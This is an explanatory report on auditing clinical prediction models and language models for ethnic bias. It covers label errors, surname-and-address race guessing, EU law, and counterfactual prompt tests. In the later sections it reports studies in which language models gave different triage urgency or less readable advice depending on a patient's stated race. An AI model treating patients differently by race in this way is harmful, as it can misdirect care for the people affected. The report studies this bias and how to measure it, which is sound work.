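| Unclear answers | The shares recorded as "unknown", "other" and "prefer not to say", and the reasons |
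| Privacy | Group totals, if individual labels could identify or endanger someone |

The advice on merging would help auditors most, because with the original categories each auditor can decide how finely to divide the patients.

Alderman and colleagues recommend that developers consult the research literature, doctors and patients to name the groups at risk before testing the model. This reduces the problem of multiple comparisons, because an auditor who has good reason to worry about three groups can test those three first and treat the rest as exploratory. Naming the groups in advance also makes it harder to drop one after seeing a bad result.

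The recommendations are voluntary, though a regulator or funder could require them. They do not set a standard list of ethnic groups or a minimum number of cases, because the project wanted them to work in any country. A team could therefore merge everyone in a dataset into "white" and "non-white" and still follow the recommendations by explaining that it had done so, which would at least let auditors know what they could not check.

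## Can an audit be trusted when labels are wrong, missing or guessed?

An audit can still be useful when some labels are wrong, as long as the errors are unrelated to the model's results. It will then find a smaller gap between groups than really exists, but will usually get the direction right. If the errors are related to the results, the measured gap can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction, and the auditor can't tell which from the labels alone. Labels guessed by a computer are particularly prone to such errors.

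### Why random errors shrink a gap

Suppose an auditor compares a model's sensitivity in groups A and B, where the true figures are s_A and s_B. Some patients have the wrong label. Let a be the share of correct labels among the diseased patients labelled A, and b the same share among those labelled B. If the errors are non-differential, the gap shrinks in a predictable way:

1. The patients labelled A are a mixture. The model catches the mislabelled ones at the usual rate for group B, so the measured sensitivity is a × s_A + (1 − a) × s_B.
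2. For the patients labelled B, it is b × s_B + (1 − b) × s_A.
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives: measured gap = (a + b − 1) × (s_A − s_B).

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B. Among patients with the condition, 95% of those labelled A and 80% of those labelled B are labelled correctly, and the rest belong to the other group. The auditor then measures a sensitivity of 0.89 in group A and 0.74 in group B, so the gap appears to be 0.15 instead of 0.20.

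Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, give the same result in terms of the shares of wrong labels, a and b. They point out that when a + b = 1, the labels contain no information about the groups, and the measured gap is zero whatever the true gap is. If a + b is above 1, the measured gap changes direction, but labels that bad are rare.

Under this formula, labelling errors hide more of the gap when a group is small. Suppose 10,000 White and 200 Roma patients have a disease, and staff record 5% of each group as the other. The recorded Roma group then contains 190 Roma patients and 500 White ones, so b is only 0.28, and a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as about 5.5. For "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" in NHS records, where at most 6% of labels match the census, the same gap would shrink to about one point even if every other label were right.

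The effect of label errors also depends on how they are divided between the groups. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, show that when two groups have equally many diseased patients, a fixed number of errors distorts the measured gap least if all the mislabelled patients belong to one group. With 100 diseased patients in each group and 50 wrong group labels, splitting the errors evenly halves the gap. If all 50 are group A patients labelled as B, the gap shrinks by only a third.

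### When the errors depend on the model's results

In another invented example, each group has 1,000 diseased patients, and the model catches 900 in group A and 700 in group B. Two hundred group B patients are mislabelled as group A, and every other label is correct. The rows differ only in which 200 patients are mislabelled.

| Mislabelled patients | Sensitivity, labelled A | Sensitivity, labelled B | Measured gap |
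|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 200 at random | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 200 whom the model caught | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 200 whom the model missed | 0.75 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

The last row could arise if the model misses patients who seldom see a doctor, since these patients are also less likely to have corrected a wrong label. The third row could arise if a computer guesses the group from the patient's address. It would assign group B patients who live in mainly group A districts to group A. These patients may also live near better hospitals and have fuller records, which would make their disease easier for the model to catch.

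### Guessing race from a surname and an address

American health insurers often don't know their members' race. Many use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates it from two census tables. The first gives the racial make-up of people with each surname and the second gives that of each neighbourhood. BISG combines them as follows:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / sum over all groups of [ P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ]

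P(place | group) is the share of the whole country's members of that group who live in the neighbourhood. Here is the calculation for a patient with an invented surname, with only three groups to keep it short:

| | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this surname | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Members of the group living in this neighbourhood, per 100,000 nationally | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| First row × second row | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
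| Probability for this patient | 29% | 57% | 14% |

The surname alone makes "Black" the least likely of the three, but the address makes it the most likely.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. This is doubtful for a group as broad as "Asian", since people called Nguyen probably live near Vietnamese families more often than people called Patel do. The method also covers only six groups, with no separate category for Lebanese patients.

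BISG is good at recognising members of large groups and poor at recognising members of small ones. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, cite these AUCs from a 2009 evaluation, which measure how well BISG separates members of each group from everyone else:

| Group | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.95 |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 0.94 |
| Black | 0.93 |
| White | 0.93 |
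| Multiracial | 0.77 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.61 |

An AUC of 0.61 is not much better than random guessing, so BISG helps least with American Indians, whom death certificates and hospital records already misclassify.

### What happens to a gap measured with guessed labels

An auditor can either give each patient the label whose probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 50%, or count each patient partly in each group, according to the probabilities. With the second method, the patient in the example counts as 0.57 of a Black patient, 0.29 of an Asian patient and 0.14 of a White patient.

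Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* why the cut-off can exaggerate a gap. In their example, 100 people from each of two racial groups apply for loans. In group A, 70 live in a rich district and 30 in a poor one, and in group B the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone from the rich district and nobody from the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. An auditor who guesses race from the district labels everyone from the rich district as group A and everyone from the poor one as group B, and finds rates of 100% and 0%.

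In their second example, the lender approves group B applicants slightly more often than their group A neighbours, but still favours the rich district. The first two columns of figures are from Chen and colleagues, and the last follows from applying the weights to the same applicants:

| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap with a cut-off | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the district | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
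| Also favours group B within each district | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Weighting gives the right answer in the first case because race makes no difference to approval within a district. When race does make a difference, weighting gives the wrong answer too. If a health model performed worse for Black patients than for White patients with the same surname and address, weighting would understate the gap.

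Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. They guessed race from the neighbourhood alone, because the public data contain no surnames. The cut-off method overestimated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting underestimated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overestimate worse and increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. An auditor who runs both methods cannot assume that the true gap lies between the two estimates, because both are too high in the lending example with a true gap of 10 points.

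In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor with two separate datasets. One has the model's results with surnames and addresses, and the other has race with surnames and addresses. They prove that even with unlimited records in both, the auditor generally can't determine the gap in results between racial groups, only the range in which it must lie.

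An invented example shows where the range comes from. Two districts each have 100 diseased patients, and the model flags 60 in the first and 80 in the second. The auditor knows how many patients in each district are Black and how many are White, but not each patient's race.

| Racial make-up | Black patients flagged, out of 100 | White sensitivity minus Black sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First district 60% Black, second 40% | 40 to 100 | −60 to +60 points |
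| First district 95% Black, second 5% | 55 to 65 | +10 to +30 points |

In the first row, the model might serve either group far better than the other. In the second, the auditor can be sure that the model misses more Black patients, but not exactly how many more. Kallus and colleagues found the same contrast in real data. The ranges were wide when they used neighbourhood and income as proxies for race in mortgage lending, and narrow when they used genetic data as the proxy in an audit of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The narrow result is less useful in practice, because a hospital that has genetic data on all its patients could probably have asked them for their ethnicity.

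### Correcting for known error rates

If the errors are non-differential, the auditor can simply reverse the shrinkage:

1. Take a random sample of the diseased patients and ask them for their own category.
2. Compare the answers with the labels to estimate a and b.
3. Divide the measured gap by a + b − 1.

In the first example, 0.15 / 0.75 gives the true value of 0.20. If the sample had given a wrong estimate of 0.70 for b, the answer would have been 0.23.

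Awasthi and colleagues tested a version of this on 2,883 professional footballers. A program guessed from each player's name whether he was English or German, and the researchers audited a model that used age and playing ability to predict whether he earned more than the median wage. The true gap in sensitivity between the two groups averaged 14 points. The uncorrected estimate of this gap was off by 8.3 points on average, and a correction based on 250 players of known nationality reduced the error to 4.6 points. With only 100 such players, the corrected estimate was off by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 8.4 when the researchers ignored the guesses and measured the gap directly among those 100.

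This was a favourable case, because a player's name gives little information about his age or ability once his nationality and wage level are known. In a second test, the researchers predicted people's income and guessed their sex from attributes like marital status and occupation, which are also related to income. This made the errors differential, and the uncorrected estimate was the closest to the truth.

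Choosing the program that guesses labels most accurately does not ensure an accurate audit. Awasthi and colleagues compared seven programs on the same income data. All guessed sex correctly for 83% to 84% of people, but their estimates of the gap between men and women ranged from 10 to 20 points, when the true gap was 11.5. The program that estimated 20 points guessed sex more accurately than the one that estimated 10.

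When the correction's assumption fails, the auditor has to ask some people for their category and use the answers to measure how the errors vary with the model's results. Awasthi and colleagues found that the auditor needs fewer answers if they start with the people whose category the program is least certain about. For a hospital auditing sensitivity, this would mean contacting diseased patients whose surname and address don't suggest a particular group.

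### Testing how wrong the guesses could be

Wastvedt and colleagues offer a method for auditors who have only probabilities from a program such as BISG and can't check them. It works for several measures, including the share of diseased patients that a model misses:

1. Calculate the weighted miss rate for the group, m_w, by adding up the group probabilities of the diseased patients whom the model missed and dividing by the total for all diseased patients.
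2. Calculate the miss rate for all patients together, m, which needs no labels.
3. Find the group's true share of diseased patients, q, from earlier research.
4. Choose a plausible range for two unknown errors. The first, e₁, is how far the probabilities overstate the group's share among the patients the model missed. The second, e₂, is the same for the patients it caught.
5. Calculate the bias for the extremes of those ranges and subtract it from m_w:

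bias = [ (1 − m_w) × m × e₁ − m_w × (1 − m) × e₂ ] / q

6. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the patients, to allow for chance as well.

Suppose a model misses 20% of all diseased patients, and the weighted calculation puts the miss rate at 25% for a group that makes up 10% of those patients. If e₁ and e₂ could each be as large as one percentage point in either direction, the group's true miss rate is between 21.5% and 28.5%. The model therefore misses the group's patients more often than average, though the size of the gap is uncertain. If the group made up only 2% of the diseased patients, the same errors would give a range from 7.5% to 42.5%, and the auditor could not tell whether the group's miss rate was above or below average.

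The researchers tried the method on 100,000 Medicare records, using a model that predicts which older American women will be diagnosed with osteoporosis within six months of a fracture. The model's false positive rate differed between groups. Some differences remained even when the researchers assumed large errors in the probabilities, as long as those errors were unrelated to the model's own. When they assumed that the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and that the probabilities misstated each group's size by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped.

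Wastvedt and colleagues consider the first assumption more realistic because they see no reason why outcomes should be harder to predict for women whose names are unusual for their racial group. This is persuasive for surnames but less so for addresses, since a woman's neighbourhood can affect whether she gets a bone scan and therefore a diagnosis. They also left out Asian and multiracial women because they could not find reliable osteoporosis rates for them, which step 3 requires. In their simulations, chance usually caused more uncertainty than the guessed labels, so for a very small group, a larger sample may help more than a better correction.

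Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, use the known error rate of the guesses to calculate the largest gap that could exist between groups. They tested the method on a model that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays, with a second model guessing each patient's sex from the image. The guesses were wrong for only 2.3% of images, and the researchers could guarantee that the gap in sensitivity between men and women was no more than about 10 percentage points. After they adjusted the model to reduce the largest possible gap, they could guarantee that it was no more than 6 points.

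The worst-case method needs very accurate guesses, especially for rare diseases. If a program wrongly labels 1% of all patients as Black, the method's assumption holds only if at least 2% of all patients both have the label "Black" and have the disease. An auditor can check this condition before starting. The method also assumes that the guesses are as accurate for the hospital's patients as they were where the developers tested them.

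### Labels that arrive after the audit

An auditor may find a label missing only because it has not arrived yet. Gosciak and colleagues studied this problem using the American Family Cohort, which holds records from more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 states. The registry that receives the practices' data keeps every update with its date, so the researchers could reconstruct what an auditor would have seen at any earlier time.

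They followed 5,310,700 adults whose race or ethnicity eventually reached the registry. For over 73% of them it arrived late, meaning after the date when it could first have been recorded, and for more than half it was at least 60 days late. These patients differed from the rest:

| | Recorded on time | Recorded late |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| Visits per year | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| White | 77.5% | 81.2% |
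| Hispanic | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Diabetes | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| High blood pressure | 20.2% | 26.9% |

In England, by contrast, patients with no recorded ethnicity are healthier than the rest. The two findings are compatible because Gosciak and colleagues left out the patients whose race was never recorded, about 11% of the total. This group may well include many people who rarely see a doctor.

The researchers then imagined an auditor comparing the health of racial groups at the end of March 2018. Of the 1,776,729 patients in this analysis, 40.9% had no recorded race yet, so the auditor would have had to leave them out. Three years later, 99.85% had one. The researchers kept the patients' health data for that quarter fixed and changed only which labels were available. The average errors in the early audit, in percentage points, were:

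| Outcome | Error in a group's rate | Error in the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar test for diabetes | 4.78 | 1.34 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| High blood pressure | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Depression | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The early audit nearly always made groups look healthier or less often tested than they were, because the sicker patients' labels had not yet arrived. Much of this error cancelled out in comparisons between two groups, because both rates were too low. For example, the rate of blood sugar testing was 5.6 points too low for Hispanic patients and 5.3 points too low for White patients, so the gap between them was off by only about 0.3 points.

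The errors were larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the early audit would have shown almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, although the real gap was more than five points. For individual practices, 13% of the early rates were wrong by more than ten points. A practice relying on such a figure could easily spend money on the wrong problem.

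Gosciak and colleagues guessed the missing labels with a version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) that also uses first names. This reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six outcomes, but it significantly improved the estimates of the gaps between groups for only three. It also tended to overestimate the rates for minority groups.

Patients' reluctance to answer seems to explain little of the delay. White patients were over-represented among the late records, but were not much more common among patients whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a known race. The delays varied between record systems and were less common at practices whose software also handled billing and administration. The dates show when the information reached the registry, so some of the delay arose after the patient had answered. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how promptly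 receptionists ask the question, but an auditor still has to wait for the data.

The study compared patients' health and care rather than auditing a prediction model. Delayed labels could affect a model audit more or less than they affected this comparison. If a model is better at spotting disease in patients with long records, an early audit would leave out many of the patients it serves best. An auditor can check for this by repeating the analysis on the same predictions after more labels have arrived. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that a health provider could exploit the delays to get a more favourable result, which is a reason to set the audit date in advance.

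### What EU law allows

Auditors in most EU countries can't expect to get ethnicity labels, and they can't use the American solution, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), to guess them. BISG needs census tables that link surnames and neighbourhoods to race, and countries that have never collected census data on race don't have these tables.

EU data protection law normally forbids organisations to process data revealing racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent and scientific research. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, allows another use in Article 10(5). Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, may exceptionally process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet several conditions:

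- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls who can see them.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

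This permission removes a legal obstacle for developers, but it doesn't require any hospital to ask patients about their ethnicity. The ban on sharing also means that an outside auditor, such as a university checking a company's model, could not get the labels under this article. As adopted, the article covers companies that provide high-risk systems but not hospitals that only use them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use AI and to systems that are not high-risk.

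Guessing ethnicity probably doesn't avoid these rules. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing sensitive data, because it could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. Inferring someone's ethnicity from their surname is at least as revealing.

### The privacy objection to guessing

A program that guesses a patient's ethnicity from her name after she has declined to state it overrides her choice. The guess may also be wrong, and she cannot correct it if nobody tells her about it. Awasthi and colleagues worry that a program built only for internal audits could later be used for other purposes. An insurer that guesses its members' race to check for discrimination can also use those guesses to treat some members unfairly because of their race.

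Bharti and colleagues reply that refusing to guess would leave unfair models undetected, and that a model may pick up the sensitive trait from other data anyway. These are good arguments for auditing, but they don't justify storing a guess in anyone's medical record. An auditor who weights each person by their probability of belonging to each group needs only the group totals, and can delete the individual probabilities after adding them up.

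A hospital that holds patients' own answers can protect their privacy by deliberately adding errors. Lamy and colleagues describe a method for two groups in which a computer randomly switches each person's label with a known probability before anyone else sees the data. Suppose it switches a quarter of the labels, and the two groups have equal numbers of diseased patients. No one can be sure from a label which group a patient belongs to, but the auditor knows that about 75% of the diseased patients under each label belong to that group, so the measured gap in sensitivity is about half the true one. True sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.70 would appear as about 0.85 and 0.75, and doubling the measured gap of 0.10 gives the true gap of 0.20.

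These errors are non-differential by design, so the correction does not depend on an untestable assumption. However, doubling the gap to correct it also doubles its margin of error. The auditor then needs roughly four times as many patients to get the same precision, which rules the method out for most small ethnic groups.

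## What do tests that insert census categories into medical prompts show?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give different medical advice when a researcher changes only the race stated in the question. The clearest examples come from older models that have since been replaced. In a November 2026 test of pain assessment, changing the patient's race made almost no difference.

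### Testing a word instead of a person

In a counterfactual test, researchers write a medical case in which race should not matter, make copies that differ only in the stated race, and compare the model's answers. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used a case in which a patient has had sudden pain in the left side for three hours, is pacing the room and has blood in the urine. The patient is, for example, a 38-year-old Black woman in one copy and a White man of the same age in another.

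The test avoids several problems of audits based on hospital records. Every group has the same cases, so the groups cannot differ in age or illness. No label is missing or wrong, and the researcher can create enough Pacific Islander patients for the statistical analysis.

When a counterfactual test inserts "Black" into a prompt, the word does not describe a real patient, and the answer depends on what the model has learned to associate with it. The test cannot show how well the model works for real Black patients, for whom it may do worse because their hospital records are shorter or their doctors missed a diagnosis. It often cannot show which answer is right either, because nobody knows what would have happened to an invented patient.

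Residual categories such as "Other" make even less sense in a prompt than in a hospital database, because in a prompt they don't refer to any particular people. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on children's emergency cases by adding one phrase at a time about race, housing, insurance or other circumstances. One of their five race labels was "Other".

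### Harder advice for Indigenous patients?

Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, took the seven categories of the 2024 standard from the Census Bureau but renamed "White" as "White or European American". Combining these with four age groups and three sexes (male, female and intersex) gave 84 patient profiles. Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, wrote 500 medical questions for each profile without being told the profile. It then answered each question, now preceded by a short description of the patient, producing 42,000 advice messages.

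The advice for American Indian or Alaska Native patients was the hardest to read in all five medical fields, followed by the advice for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. These two groups and Black patients also got the longest answers. White and Asian patients got the most readable answers. The gaps roughly doubled when the researchers compared combinations of sex and ethnicity.

The same ranking in five fields is unlikely to be pure chance, but it is unclear what the readability scores measured. Advice for men and for women had average scores above school grade 22, which means a reader would need more than 22 years of education. The formula depends on the number of words per sentence, so it may have counted bulleted lists without full stops as very long sentences. If so, part of the gap could come from longer lists rather than harder language. Kondrup and Imouza did not check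 whether the advice was medically correct.

The design is also not a strict counterfactual test, because each profile had its own questions. But with 6,000 messages per ethnic group, differences between the questions should mostly average out. The paper presents only results significant at the 5% level and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

### Who gets seen first in an emergency department?

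Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, used real emergency records and inserted every combination of two sexes and six races. The models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Some models answered directly, and some also answered after reasoning step by step. The table gives average ratings for eight of the 11 combinations of model and method:

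| Model | Rated most urgent | Rated least urgent | Significant difference by race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Native Hawaiian women, 2.38 | White men, 3.05 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini, step by step | Native Hawaiian women, 2.51 | White men, 2.74 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Hispanic men, 2.89 | American Indian men and women, 3.18 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black women, 2.52 | White men and Asian men, 3.10 | Yes |
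| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | Black women, 3.02 | Native Hawaiian men, 3.16 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | American Indian men and Native Hawaiian men, 2.46 | White men, 2.52 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hispanic men, 2.81 | Black men, 2.90 | No |
| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian women, 2.84 | Native Hawaiian men, 2.91 | No |

The largest gap, in GPT-4o mini, was about two thirds of an urgency level. In Lee and colleagues' figures, White men came last in three of the 11 combinations, tied for last in a fourth, and never came first. These results do not support the paper's claim that White men were the least preferred group in all models.

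Where the models put White men last, the pattern was the opposite of the disparities usually found in American health care. The researchers suggest that the later training developers use to teach models to behave acceptably may have overcorrected, but they did not test this. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in GPT-4o mini without eliminating it.

The study's categories only partly match the official ones. They include no Middle Eastern or North African group, and the Pacific Islander group is called "Native Hawaiian/Asian Pacific Islander". This label mixes two official categories, so it is unclear whether it covers, for example, a Filipino patient.

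### Any change of wording can change the answer

Language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, whether or not those changes concern race. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Without the second test, a researcher could easily have attributed nearly all the changes in the first to gender.

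Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier test of racial bias in pain treatment. Five of the 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, but in four of the five, harmless rewording had a significant effect too. Their method can still detect real bias, since it found a small but clear gender bias when they applied it to guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

Lee and colleagues had no such comparison. Their evidence is somewhat stronger than a count of changed answers, because they tested whether ratings moved consistently in one direction. But they used only one wording for each group, so the shift for Native Hawaiian women could come from that wording.

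### Pain assessment in 17 models

Young and Matthews dealt with this problem by measuring how often each model changed its answer when they sent the same prompt again. They tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, some with more than one setting. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, a strong painkiller. Most of the evidence comes from 50 cases written by a clinician.

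None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Changing the patient's race or sex altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did. Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected for fewer comparisons at a time, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest was 0.17 points on the pain scale, far too small for a patient to notice.

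The evidence on opioids is weaker. The data from the 50 cases ruled out only gaps of more than about 16 percentage points in how often the models offered an opioid. About half of the model versions offered one to at least 95% of White men, so other groups could not have been offered opioids much more often. The models also had to answer in a fixed format with a one-sentence explanation, and longer answers might reveal more differences.

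The recommended dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's race. One model recommended the high dose for a White man in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

This study left out Middle Eastern patients, as well as American Indians and Pacific Islanders, the two groups for which *Dr. Bias* found the least readable advice. Its results therefore do not contradict *Dr. Bias*. The studies also measured different things, and a model can rate everyone's pain equally but still write more complicated advice for some patients.

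### Labels, names and dialects

A woman from Samoa who asks a chatbot about a rash is unlikely to call herself "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander". She might say she is Samoan, give her name, or mention neither. Doctors often leave race out of their notes too. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found it in only 4.3% of the hospital discharge notes they examined.

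Other ways of signalling race can lead to different conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a label, a first name, earlier conversations or dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two of these signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. A researcher who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the one supported by the majority of signals about a third of the time.

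One reason is that models often do not infer race from the signal. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of users labelled as Black but at most 36% of those with typically Black names. Another reason is that each signal changes more than the user's apparent race. A prompt in African American English differs from the standard version in grammar and vocabulary, and one of the models gave different advice in response to the dialect without ever guessing that the user was Black.

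A single name can also produce a misleading result. In the pain study, one model appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group, and nearly all of the gap came from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker. If they had used only that name for White men, they might have reported a bias against them.

Labels are useful because they change little else in the prompt, but they may exaggerate the effect of race in ordinary use. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found stronger bias with very explicit signals than with subtle ones.

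### How models represent race internally

Researchers can also change a patient's race inside a model without writing it in the prompt. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, copied the internal activity that a sentence such as "The patient is Black" produced in OLMo-7B, and inserted it while the model processed a hospital summary. They could change a patient's gender by altering a single layer, one of the successive stages of the model's processing. Information about race was spread over several layers and was harder to change. The model classified about 8 percentage points more patients as at risk of depression when the inserted activity represented a Black patient than when it represented a White patient. When the prompt stated the patient's race instead, the gap was about 4 points.

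Ahsan and Wallace searched Google's Gemma 2 models for the associations behind such differences. They used a tool that splits a model's activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to certain words. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. Strengthening it raised the share of patients predicted to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by less than 10 points.

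These figures show that the models had linked race with violence, but not what effect the word "Black" would have in an ordinary prompt, because the researchers turned the feature up artificially. None of the models' explanations mentioned race, so a doctor who read them would not have noticed its influence.

### Would another study find the same?

Researchers often use another language model to judge written advice, which is harder to compare than a pain score. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three models judge the same answers to mental health questions. The models' judgments of what the answers recommended barely agreed, with an average agreement of 0.118 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models' judgments gave opposite, statistically significant results for which of two writing styles led to more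 advice to see a doctor.

The researchers found no significant racial differences in the treatment advice. They report that errors and omissions differed between groups only with particular pairs of answering and judging models, so a significant result from one pair is weak evidence about language models in general.

Most of the racial differences described here also come from models that developers have replaced with newer ones. Llama-3-8B, OLMo-7B, Gemma 2 and all the models in the triage study are at least a year and a half old, and GPT-5.2 has successors. The pain study included some recent models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, which came out in October 2026, but not the most capable ones available.

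Newer models are not necessarily fairer, and results from one copy of a model may not hold for another copy of the same model. Young and Matthews ran a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on their own computer and a less compressed copy through an online service. The online copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, but the patients' race made no clear difference in either copy.

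### When the answer should change

A model should sometimes give different answers when only the patient's ethnicity changes. If an English doctor asks a model to calculate a man's heart risk with QRISK3, the result should change when she corrects his ethnicity from White to Bangladeshi, because the formula includes ethnicity. The same correction should not change the model's answer if she asks how much pain he is in. Yang and colleagues point out that their method measures whether a model is sensitive to a characteristic, but not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. A researcher has to decide this for each case before running the test.

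American labels are also poorly suited to testing models for British patients. A model trained mainly on American text may interpret "Asian" in a British doctor's notes in the broader American sense. A test for the NHS would need groups such as "Pakistani" and "Gypsy or Irish Traveller". Other countries need their own lists too. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and compared the ethnicity of the patients they generated with China's population figures. Some researchers follow no official list. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, treated "Arab" and "Middle Eastern" as separate groups, although an Egyptian patient could belong to both.

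*CLINIC* (2025), a set of tests for medical language models, includes instructions for swapping a patient's nationality, for example from Indian to Nigerian. Nationality can differ from birthplace, so a test of birthplace would need different cases. For example, if one patient grew up in the Philippines and another in Sweden, and both have had a cough for a month, a good model should be quicker to suggest a tuberculosis test for the patient who grew up in the Philippines.
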